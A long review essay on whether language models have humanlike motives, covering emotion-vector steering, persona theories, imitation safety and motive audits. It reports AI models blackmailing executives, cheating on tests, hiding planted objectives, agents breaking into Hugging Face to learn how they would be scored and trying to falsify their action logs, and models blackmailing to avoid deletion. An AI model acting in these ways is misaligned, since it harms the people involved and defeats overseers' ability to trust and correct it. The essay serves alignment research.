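In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested whether representations of emotion affect what an assistant does. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it read the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They called the resulting pattern for each emotion an emotion vector.

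The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain. When the researchers raised the dose from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active, though only the number in the message had changed.

To test whether the vectors influence preferences, the researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to rate each activity the way chess players are rated. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, an activity that Claude chose half the time would then be chosen 77 percent of the time. Strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered the rating by 303 points, which would reduce the share from half to 15 percent.

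The vectors also affected serious misbehaviour. In one scenario, Claude plays an email assistant at a company and learns that another AI is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that an early version of the model used blackmail in 22 percent of trials across a set of similar scenarios, though the released version rarely does. The model chose blackmail 72 percent of the time when the researchers slightly strengthened the "desperate" vector, and never when they strengthened "calm" instead.

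A little anger made blackmail more common, but a lot made the model expose the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. This is roughly what we might expect of a furious employee.

In another test, Claude had to write programs whose requirements it could not meet honestly. As its attempts failed, the "desperate" vector became more active. The rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent with this vector strongly suppressed to 70 percent with it strongly boosted. In one boosted run, Claude's reasoning showed no sign of desperation as it explained a shortcut that worked only on the test cases.

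These experiments weaken the actress comparison. An actress can imagine her character's despair without acting on it in her own life, but in a chatbot, whatever predicts what a desperate Assistant would do also chooses what the assistant does. Anthropic suggests comparing the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings shape the performance. A model predicting Ruth's behavior only represents her tiredness, but when it predicts the Assistant's, its representation of the Assistant's desperation can function partly as a motive.

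These vectors do only part of what emotions do in a person, however. The same vectors track the emotions of the user, of fictional characters and of the Assistant, with no sign that the Assistant's have special status. They mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no such lasting activity in the model. The model can, however, use earlier words to activate the same emotion again. It also has nothing that corresponds to the hypothalamus, which makes Ruth hungry whether or not she has ever read about hunger.

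### Machinery that isn't human

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the idea that training on human text produces human-like motives in *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page that accompanies their book. They accept that the text makes human concepts more prominent in an AI and that some of its drives might be loosely related to those concepts, but argue that learning the word "kindness" doesn't make a system steer towards what people mean by it. They describe AIs as driven by a "complex tangle of machinery", and cite chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic.

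One of the emotion experiments shows what such a tangle could look like. A user told Claude that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally suggested, politely, that coincidence was the most likely explanation. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "loving" vector, Claude encouraged the user to keep painting and spoke of the "gift". The vector, which came from stories about loving characters, made the reply warmer, but the reply also endorsed a delusion. The result shows that a recognisable human concept can be at work in a model without making it respond as a wise friend would. It doesn't show that the machinery is alien, because loving people sometimes endorse delusions too.

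Some mistakes look much less human. Language models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, then apologised and said yes. Researchers have also found strings of apparent gibberish that make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, though such strings would not sway an ordinary person.

Marks and colleagues reply that an author can write a character badly. If someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know the real boiling point. On this view, the network portrays a competent person badly, and the gibberish has an effect like getting the character drunk.

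This is plausible for the arithmetic, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as support and strange behaviour can be attributed to a poor performance. The theory is more convincing where it predicts how training will change a model, as it does with requests to cheat. Knowing the Assistant's character may also be less useful if a meaningless string can override it.

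The interpretability evidence may also be biased. Marks and colleagues point out that representations inherited from human text may be easier to recognise than ones a model develops later. If so, researchers would find mostly human concepts because they know how to look for those.

### More reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human text. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level entirely by playing against themselves, and whatever drives their moves did not come from a human character. Language models could acquire similar goal-directed behaviour in post-training.

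Marks and colleagues give two reasons why this might not have happened so far. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has. Second, a network that can simulate people with goals already has a way to pursue goals, so training may adapt it instead of building another, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for wings and flippers. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their original training text, but in another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities.

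Byrnes expects the balance to change, and to explain why he divides a model's behaviour into three parts. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 percent of a base model's behaviour is grumpy or incoherent, 45 percent is nice and would stay nice in any circumstances, and 5 percent is nice only until betrayal would benefit the model. Human raters can remove the first part, but they can't tell the two kinds of niceness apart, so the ratio between them stays at nine to one, now 90 percent and 10 percent. The ratio is that favourable only because people who write nice things usually aren't plotting anything.

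Training on tasks with checkable answers then rewards whatever succeeds. Byrnes thinks this increases the treacherous part at the expense of the others, and he cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more. Some of the cheating came from faulty training tasks that developers can fix. He isn't sure whether models could ever gain competence this way without the treacherous part growing relative to the others. On his account, human text is the only source of the model's decent motives, so they should matter less as more of its behaviour comes from reward.

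Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their account is complete or will last. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they report no intuitive sense that the Assistant's character had become a worse guide to behaviour. This is only an impression, from people who work on one company's models. They think human-like characters might fit less well if developers train models to do things no person does, such as running hundreds of factories at once. But later models also learn from text written by earlier assistants. The character that post-training selects could therefore remain stable and still become less human, as more of it comes from earlier AIs.

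Reinforcement learning could also add a motive without changing any of the model's personas. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking. The network might learn to switch personas until it finds one that keeps the user interested. The system as a whole would then behave as though it wanted to hold the user's attention, even though none of the personas did. Marks and colleagues call the part that chooses between personas a router. They expect it to be crude, with a goal that developers could guess from the training, but it can still mislead people.

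They give the example of a model that has learned two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might do this by making Alice lie, in which case a probe for lying might detect the lie. Or it might answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the Olympics, in which case Bob would be sincere in saying he doesn't know who won.

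## Does knowing what people want make a model safer?

Suppose a model can predict which outcomes a person would welcome and which would horrify them. Developers might build a system that aims for whatever the model predicts people value, but they would need some way to make the system pursue that target. Or they might build a system that imitates people, since a system that only does what a person would do should be about as dangerous as a person. The imitation would then have to stay accurate in situations that nobody has demonstrated.

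### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky used a story about a genie to explain how hard it is to specify what people want. Your mother is trapped in a building, and you wish for her to be far from its centre. The genie throws her out of the building. You also wanted her to be alive and unhurt, but you didn't say so. Someone writing a goal into a computer program would have the same trouble with everything else people care about.

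Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made it much easier to specify human values for an AI. A system that understands those values might still lie about them or say nothing, but GPT-4 would answer when asked whether an outcome was good. Barnett thought its answers were nearly as reliable as an average person's, so developers could use such a model as a rough "human value function". He said he wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cared about those values. But he thought MIRI researchers had expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to make an AI care about them, and that they should now be more optimistic. As evidence of what they had expected, he cited a 2017 talk in which Soares showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding a room because its instructions left out most of what Mickey wanted. Soares had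 called this a fairly realistic picture of AI.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what it prefers. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have no reliable way to give a system even a simple goal, and a complicated goal is even harder to give.

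Item 21 of *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, offers a reason for the difference. If a model wrongly believes that Ruth loves parties, the next invitation she refuses will be evidence against that belief. But suppose one system's goal is to make Ruth happy and another's is to get her to press a thumbs-up button. If both write the same email in training, nothing in the training corrects the second system. It may act differently from the first only later, when it finds another way to get the button pressed.

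The argument about who had predicted what was partly about timing. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky had applauded a remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett is right that developers can now consult a model of human values before anyone has built a superintelligence. Few people in that debate had planned for this, but it is less clear how much it helps.

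One commenter summarised the hopeful view as a very short program that asks GPT what's good and does it. Another replied that an equally short program could "dial a random phone number" and ask a stranger, and that nobody thinks this would make a superintelligence safe. A third objected that a stranger would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model could be built into the system and follow everything it was considering. That is a good reason to expect better advice from a language model than from a stranger, but something still has to make the system act on the advice.

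Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, asked how the other side knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't have them, and what that claim even meant. This is a fair challenge. If having a motive means that it shapes one's choices in new situations, then an assistant that reliably does what users mean in situations it never saw in training is arguably moved by their wishes. Vojta Kovarik, who shared much of MIRI's view, granted that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the problem was to make powerful systems care *robustly*, without competing motives and in a way that generalises correctly and survives much heavier optimisation.

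Kovarik's version of the dispute is more useful than the original because researchers can test how well an assistant's apparent concern for users holds up as conditions change. Pessimists answer that good behaviour today is little evidence of how an assistant would behave under those changed conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that a few humanlike drives wouldn't be enough for a good future, because helping people flourish is rarely the most efficient way to achieve some other goal.

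### Learning people's mistakes

Even a system that cared about human judgements could go wrong by learning them too well. Item 20 of *AGI Ruin* points out that the people who rate a model's answers make systematic errors, which a good learner will also learn.

Suppose raters score draft emails out of 10. An honest draft deserves a 7 and a flattering one a 6. If the raters' errors were random, they would average out over thousands of ratings, and the model would learn scores of about 7 and 6. But if raters always give flattery 2 extra points, the model learns 7 and 8 and ranks the flattering draft higher. Collecting more ratings only brings its estimate for the flattering draft closer to 8. The problem also grows with the number of drafts the model can choose from, because the highest score may go to whichever draft benefits most from the raters' bias. Yudkowsky concludes that a system which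 perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters. This conclusion assumes an extremely powerful system, though biased ratings are a problem even without one.

Knowing about an error can also help correct it. A model can represent both Ruth's optimism about the bus and the real journey time. Similarly, it might represent both the 8 that raters will give a draft and the 6 the draft deserves. Training on the ratings rewards the model for acting on the raters' score. A developer who wants it to act on the deserved score has to specify which part of the rating is a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't determine that.

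Barnett replies to this kind of worry that human-level judgement is a reasonable standard, and the one that Yudkowsky's own stories imply. An ordinary person would know not to throw your mother out of a building. But people judge a few realistic options at a time. A system that searched millions of strange outcomes for the one with the highest score would test the same judgements much more severely.

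### Would a faithful imitator be safe?

An imitator does whatever it predicts a person would do, including the things people do badly, rather than searching for the highest score. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a human, which an advanced imitator shouldn't be.

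They then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. One, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, is that a model able to simulate people making plans must contain a planning subroutine, which would then discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over people.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the argument confuses two kinds of planning. To predict how Ruth will get out of a dinner, a model has to plan as she does: briefly, a little lazily, and with concern for Daniel's feelings. It doesn't need to plan how to use every resource on Earth to guarantee she never has to go out again, because Ruth would never make such a plan.

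Their other answer is that a planning subroutine doesn't carry out its plans. It takes a goal, a list of available actions, and an account of what those actions would do. In Ruth's case these might be staying at home, the excuses she could send, and how Daniel would take each one. The subroutine then returns "say you have a cold", which is stored in the computer's memory as part of a prediction. To pursue a scheme of its own, the subroutine would have to plan with a different list of actions, such as writing particular values to particular memory locations to affect the outside world. Predicting Ruth doesn't require that list, because those actions aren't available to her.

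This second answer is weaker once the model runs an assistant. If the assistant has access to Ruth's email account, the program around it actually sends the excuse. People then have to rely on the first answer, that the plan is only a human one. A human plan can still be harmful, as the blackmail experiments with Claude showed, but it is unlikely to be a plan for conquering the world.

Another of the six arguments concerns a part of the model that decides what to think about in order to predict accurately. This part has a goal and might conclude that seizing more computers would improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter answer that it has no reason to believe it can affect the outside world. In its past experience, its choices have changed only the current computation, which ends when the prediction comes out. A view of the world in which its choices affect nothing else fits that experience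 perfectly and is simpler than one in which they also affect a computer on Earth. The model can contain much knowledge about Earth without representing how its own choices would change it.

A third argument is that a hidden agent inside the model might imitate people during training so that training doesn't change it, then pursue its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training this agent would do nothing useful except approve the work of whatever part does the imitating, so training should repurpose the parts of the network that make up the agent. They admit that this isn't conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the network.

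The argument seems strong for a system that only imitates, and for the danger of extinction. It applies less well to current assistants. An assistant that learns by sending messages and reading the replies has plenty of experience affecting the outside world, so the simpler view no longer fits. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. They think those agents could well cause extinction and that regulators should restrict them.

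### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes accepts that imitators aren't ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that this won't protect anyone for long. He thinks that if an AI does something impressive, such as founding a company and running it for years, then in practice it either copied skilled people or wanted some outcome and searched for actions that would bring it about. He calls the second "consequentialism".

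Searching in this way tends to make harmless goals dangerous. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", since an undetected lie brings the system no penalty. A goal of making someone happy might lead the system to drug them.

If language models always get their abilities mainly from imitation, Byrnes says, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and someone will eventually build a superintelligence by another method that relies on consequentialism. If someone instead finds a way to push language models far beyond human knowledge, he thinks that would require adding the same consequentialism. In either case, he argues, the most powerful systems will be ruthless unless researchers discover how to prevent it.

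Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented writing, science and industry without anyone giving them training data. To do the same, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this would have to depend on whether the ideas worked, or errors would build up. Over the centuries, the new learning would then dilute what the models had absorbed from human text.

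A commenter pointed out that people also pursue outcomes and invent things, and most aren't ruthless, because they have social instincts. A good enough imitator might copy those instincts along with the abilities. Byrnes replied that models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an advanced branch of mathematics, but not the process by which the person changes, at least not in a way that would carry over to a new subject.

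The dilemma is persuasive about where the danger would come from, but less so about how certain it is. If a language model makes discoveries well beyond anything in its training text, that is evidence against the first possibility but not the second. It then matters whether reinforcement learning on top of imitation erases the humanlike motives or makes the model better at acting on them. Byrnes expects the motives to fade. The same commenter suggested that a system built on human imitation might keep humanlike goals as it became more capable. Neither the sealed box nor the behaviour of older game-playing programs, which never had such motives, shows which is right.

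### Copying someone who knows more

Imitation can also fail when the person being copied knew something the copier doesn't. Suppose Ruth is free on half of all Saturdays. She checks a paper calendar in her kitchen, accepts Daniel's invitation if she is free, and declines if she isn't. An assistant trained on her emails has never seen the calendar. It learns that she accepts half the time, so it accepts each invitation with probability 0.5, whether or not she is free.

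The trouble starts with the next sentence. When Ruth herself accepts, a reader can use Bayes' rule to work out that she is free:

P(free | Ruth accepts) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

But the assistant accepted at random, without looking at the calendar, so its acceptance is no evidence about her Saturday:

P(free | the assistant accepts) = P(free) = 0.5

If the assistant treats its own words as Ruth's, it concludes with certainty that she is free. It then adds "See you at seven!", even though half the time she has another commitment.

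Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. In their example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A copier who doesn't know opens one at random and is then certain of finding the prize, because the opened box contained it in every demonstration.

Their solution is to treat the system's own actions as interventions, so the system learns from what its actions lead to but not from the fact that it took them. The assistant can then learn about the calendar from Daniel's reply, "Isn't that your mother's weekend?", but not from its own acceptance. People may do something similar, since the brain appears to send its senses a copy of each command to the muscles, which could be why people can't tickle themselves. Ortega and colleagues show that, under broad conditions,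 a system that follows this rule can come to act as the expert does. However, the system has to know what causes what, which text alone doesn't always reveal. In this example, it has to know that the calendar determines the reply and not the reverse. The problem doesn't arise if the assistant can read the calendar.

An assistant can make up a person's hidden motive and then act on it. Ruth writes "I'm exhausted" when she is exhausted. An assistant writing on her behalf might use the phrase because it is a common excuse, then treat its own words as evidence that she is exhausted and cancel her Sunday plans as well.

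Mistakes like these weaken Cohen and Hutter's premise that an advanced imitator will imitate well, because more emails of the same kind wouldn't fix them. A copy of Ruth may therefore not do what Ruth would do, though these mistakes don't make it likely that the copy would seize power.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

One way to supply what demonstrations leave out is to infer a reward with inverse reinforcement learning and train the model on that reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, explain how this fits language models. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the result is the text with that token added. The reward is therefore the only unknown in the usual description of a decision problem.

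In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) tested a simple version. They described each answer with eight numbers covering its helpfulness, harmlessness, topics and length. A small classifier then learned to tell expert answers from the model's own using only these numbers and their combinations. The more an answer resembled the experts', the higher its reward. As the model improved, the researchers retrained the classifier on its latest answers to detect the remaining differences.

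They used a small model from the Qwen family and up to 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. Another language model then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original. The table shows how often the trained model won, leaving out ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Inferred reward only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
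| Imitation, then inferred reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, the inferred reward worked best when the model had first been trained to imitate them. With 500, it beat imitation even without that first step, so the demonstrations contained useful information that the model hadn't learned by copying them. Learning how the experts balanced the eight features also mattered. When the researchers instead rewarded the imitating model directly for helpfulness and harmlessness, its win rate fell to 73.8 percent.

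This is a useful training method, but it recovers much less than a motive. Despite the title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can find what *people* want. The researchers also chose the eight features. If an expert answered gently because a child seemed frightened, the classifier could detect that only through its effect on features such as length and harmlessness. Wiliński and colleagues say that keeping the features few and readable doesn't stop a model from exploiting the reward, but makes this easier to find.

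### Teaching the reasons

Developers can also tell a model why it should behave a certain way. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, a document it uses to train its general models. An earlier version listed separate principles. The new one keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases, but mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it asks for. For example, it asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it.

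Giving a model the reasons for a behaviour might make it safer, because a demonstration alone is consistent with many reasons. An assistant that refuses to blackmail an executive may care about the executive, or may just expect to get caught. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers trained two models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both models on the same examples of those preferences. Each model generalised in line with the value it had read about, so the explanations must have made the difference.

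In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared teaching a model reasons with showing it examples, in more serious situations. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 percent.

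Next, they produced answers that also discussed the ethics of the situation. They gave the model that wrote the answers extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and respect human decisions, and removed those instructions before training. The actions in the answers were still good, but training on these answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3 percent. A larger set of the same kind reduced it to about 1 percent.

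Training on 3 million tokens of advice about other people's dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the resulting model also behaved better on a broader assessment. In these conversations, a user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant, which did not face the dilemma itself, gave careful advice. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely; without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

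In another set of experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on the picture of AI it learned from its original training text, often from science fiction. The results fit the persona selection model, since the stories change which characters post-training can select.

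These results are good evidence that training on reasons can generalise better than training on actions alone, but weaker evidence that the model acts *for* those reasons. The answers written with extra instructions may have been better in other ways, and the "reasoning" was an explanation addressed to the user. People can give a sincere and detailed explanation of a choice they never made, so a model might learn to produce good explanations alongside good behaviour without one causing the other. The models also gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, which suggests they hadn't fully taken on the character in the documents.

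Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning tasks reward cheating. Developers would have to fix the rewards to prevent that.

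## Can a model's own motives be read from its outputs?

Developers see what a model writes and have to guess the motive behind it, much as Ruth's friends have to guess hers. Suppose Ruth shows an AI assistant her budget for buying a flat, and it replies, "You've left out the legal fees. They'll probably come to about £1,500, so you'd run short in March." The assistant may have given this correct and useful answer out of concern for Ruth, because it wants her approval, or because it wants a high score from the program that grades its answers. Concern here means only that the effect on Ruth shapes what the assistant writes, whether or not it feels anything.

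Any two of these motives would lead to different answers in some other situation. Suppose the grading program has a list of costs and gives a point for each one the answer gets right.

| Motives | Situation | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Concern or approval | Ruth has set her heart on a flat she can't afford | Concern: tell her. Approval: praise the budget |
| Concern or high score | The program's list contains an out-of-date fee | Concern: give the correct fee. High score: give the old one |
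| Approval or high score | Ruth says she is sick of long lists | Approval: keep it short. High score: list every cost |

An assistant could also have all three motives, and then its answer would depend on which one won.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to models as well as people, so developers can't infer a model's motives from its behaviour without some assumptions. But they have advantages that Ruth's friends lack. They can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, change one sentence and see what happens, and examine its internal activity. However, assumptions that work for people may fail for a model, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

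### Why rewarding good answers doesn't separate the motives

An assistant might have a mixture of three tendencies, with a weight of 6 on concern, 3 on approval and 1 on getting a high score. If all three lead to the answer about legal fees, rewarding that answer strengthens all three. Multiplying each weight by 1.5 gives 9, 4.5 and 1.5, which is still a ratio of 6 to 3 to 1. Real training adjusts billions of connections, but it also has only the answers to work from. For this reason, Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2*, human raters can't favour lasting niceness over niceness that ends once betrayal becomes advantageous.

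Developers could train the assistant on the situations in the table. If they reward it for telling Ruth that she can't afford the flat, the wish for approval will weaken. The wish for a high score is much harder to train away, because the answer developers reward is always the one that earns a high score. A score-seeking assistant can therefore pass every test that a concerned one passes. The two behave differently only where the grading is wrong or absent.

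Training favours the score-seeker where the grading is wrong. If each out-of-date fee in the program's list halves the weight on concern, three of them would reduce it from 6 to 0.75, which is less than the weight on getting a high score.

This assumes that different motives produce exactly the same answers, and they may not. Amram found faint traces of hostility in a hostile assistant's harmless advice. If concern and score-seeking also lead to slightly different wording, a grader that detected the difference could reward one motive over the other. But someone would first have to find out which wording goes with which motive.

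### Audits with a known answer

Nobody knows an ordinary assistant's true motives, so researchers can check guesses about a model's motives only if they planted those motives themselves. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this objective, then had four teams investigate it without telling them what to look for. Three teams found the objective. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internal connections and training data. In a similar experiment that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that talking to models wasn't enough to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

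People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore built AI agents to investigate instead, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the agents also uncovered a model's hidden goal.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on a much larger set of models. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached, and trained them not to confess. An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses described the hidden behaviour.

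| What the investigator could do besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text, with a second AI writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choose the opening words of the model's replies, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The improvement came from the second AI. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for continuing text, writing users' messages or opening replies, its success rate stayed at about 35 percent.

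Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had relatively mild training against confessing. The average fell to 22.2 percent with models that had learned it from example conversations and had stricter training against confessing. With these harder models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

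Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without concealing it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. This result is encouraging, but the test included only five models.

Finding a hidden behaviour is easier than finding the motive behind it. Some of Sheshadri and colleagues' models agree with users even when the users are wrong. An investigator can succeed on the benchmark by reporting this, without knowing whether the model wants approval, wants a high score or has just learned a habit. Investigators sometimes misread the behaviour itself. One group of models becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and investigators who read descriptions of this mistook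 it for sycophancy.

Some successes also depended on traces of how the researchers had planted the behaviour. One group of models gives Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback. When the investigator had these models write the user's messages, they wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. This clue helped the investigator find the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, depending on how the model had learned it. A motive that emerged from ordinary training might leave no such clue.

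Critics add that planting a behaviour can damage a model in ways that make it unlike any real assistant. They examined smaller versions of the same models, built on Alibaba's Qwen, that had learned from documents. Of 18,584 replies, 15.2 percent mentioned the fictional model or company in those documents. In a sample of 300 such replies, 41 percent answered questions that had nothing to do with AI. About half of these replies to unrelated questions also stated the hidden behaviour as fact, which makes it easy to detect.

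Other models with planted behaviours followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences than the models they came from. That could make an audit harder, because an investigator might mistake the damage for a motive. The Qwen figures don't apply directly to Sheshadri and colleagues' main results, which came from the larger Llama models. But Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises more diffusely.

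### What did OpenAI's agents want?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored and were less interested in stealing the answers.

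The evidence was about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files they had sent one another. METR had an AI model label the reasons 100 of the agents gave when they joined the attack. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 and finding solutions or records for about 30.

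The agents' beliefs support this ranking. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers and to fail anyone who hadn't used the permitted method. Stolen answers would therefore have been of little use, while details of the scorer might have helped them fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't have the check they expected. Someone who knew the real rules, but not what the agents believed, could easily have misjudged what they wanted.

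The records also make it unlikely that the agents were just confused about what they were allowed to do. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

The finding that nearly all the agents were interested in the scorer looks fairly firm, but the ranking of motives is weaker. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want other agents' records to learn about the scorer. If 15 of the 60 labels for the scorer should have gone to solutions or records, the two motives would tie at 45 each. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, assigned the labels, and METR found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

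METR couldn't run the unreleased model behind the other 95 percent, so it couldn't test whether that model still attacked in different circumstances. According to the news site The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and, ideally, remove parts of the training data to see what difference this makes.

Wanting a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did, because some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. They may have cared about the group or been following a habit, since one researcher told METR that developers had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Developers might help distinguish these explanations from pure score-seeking by having the same model monitor other agents and giving it a high score for reporting misbehaviour. A model that cared only about its own score would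 report the other agents, while one that was loyal to the group might not.

In an earlier progress report, METR (2026) also considered the incentives that companies' training had created and cases where an absence of evidence was informative. It gave little weight to benchmarks that measure a model's tendencies.

### Written reasoning as evidence

METR's conclusion depends on the agents' written reasoning, which many current models produce before they act. There is some evidence that this reasoning is trustworthy in this case. The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read it.

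A model's stated reason may have little to do with what it does, just as people can sincerely explain choices they never made. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes two studies of models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them, behavior that looks like a wish to survive. When Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction telling the model to consider how the situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals, Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail fell from 86 percent to 18 percent. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it chose blackmail.

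The fall to 18 percent shows that the instruction mattered a great deal, but it doesn't rule out a wish to survive. Almost any misbehaviour will disappear if researchers change enough of the situation. Similarly, Ruth might love parties and still stay at home whenever the railway cancels her train. Macar's result is stronger evidence against the self-preservation explanation, because it concerns the stated reason itself.

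An action that looks malicious can have an innocent cause. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the program that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or may have made a mistake, and developers would need to respond differently to each. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, offers six practice environments for telling such causes apart and a method that begins by listing possible explanations.

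Researchers have found some explanations for models' behaviour that are hard to anticipate. DeepSeek R1 deceived people in one environment because it was following the pattern of earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats test situations as puzzles, according to Rajamanoharan and Nanda.

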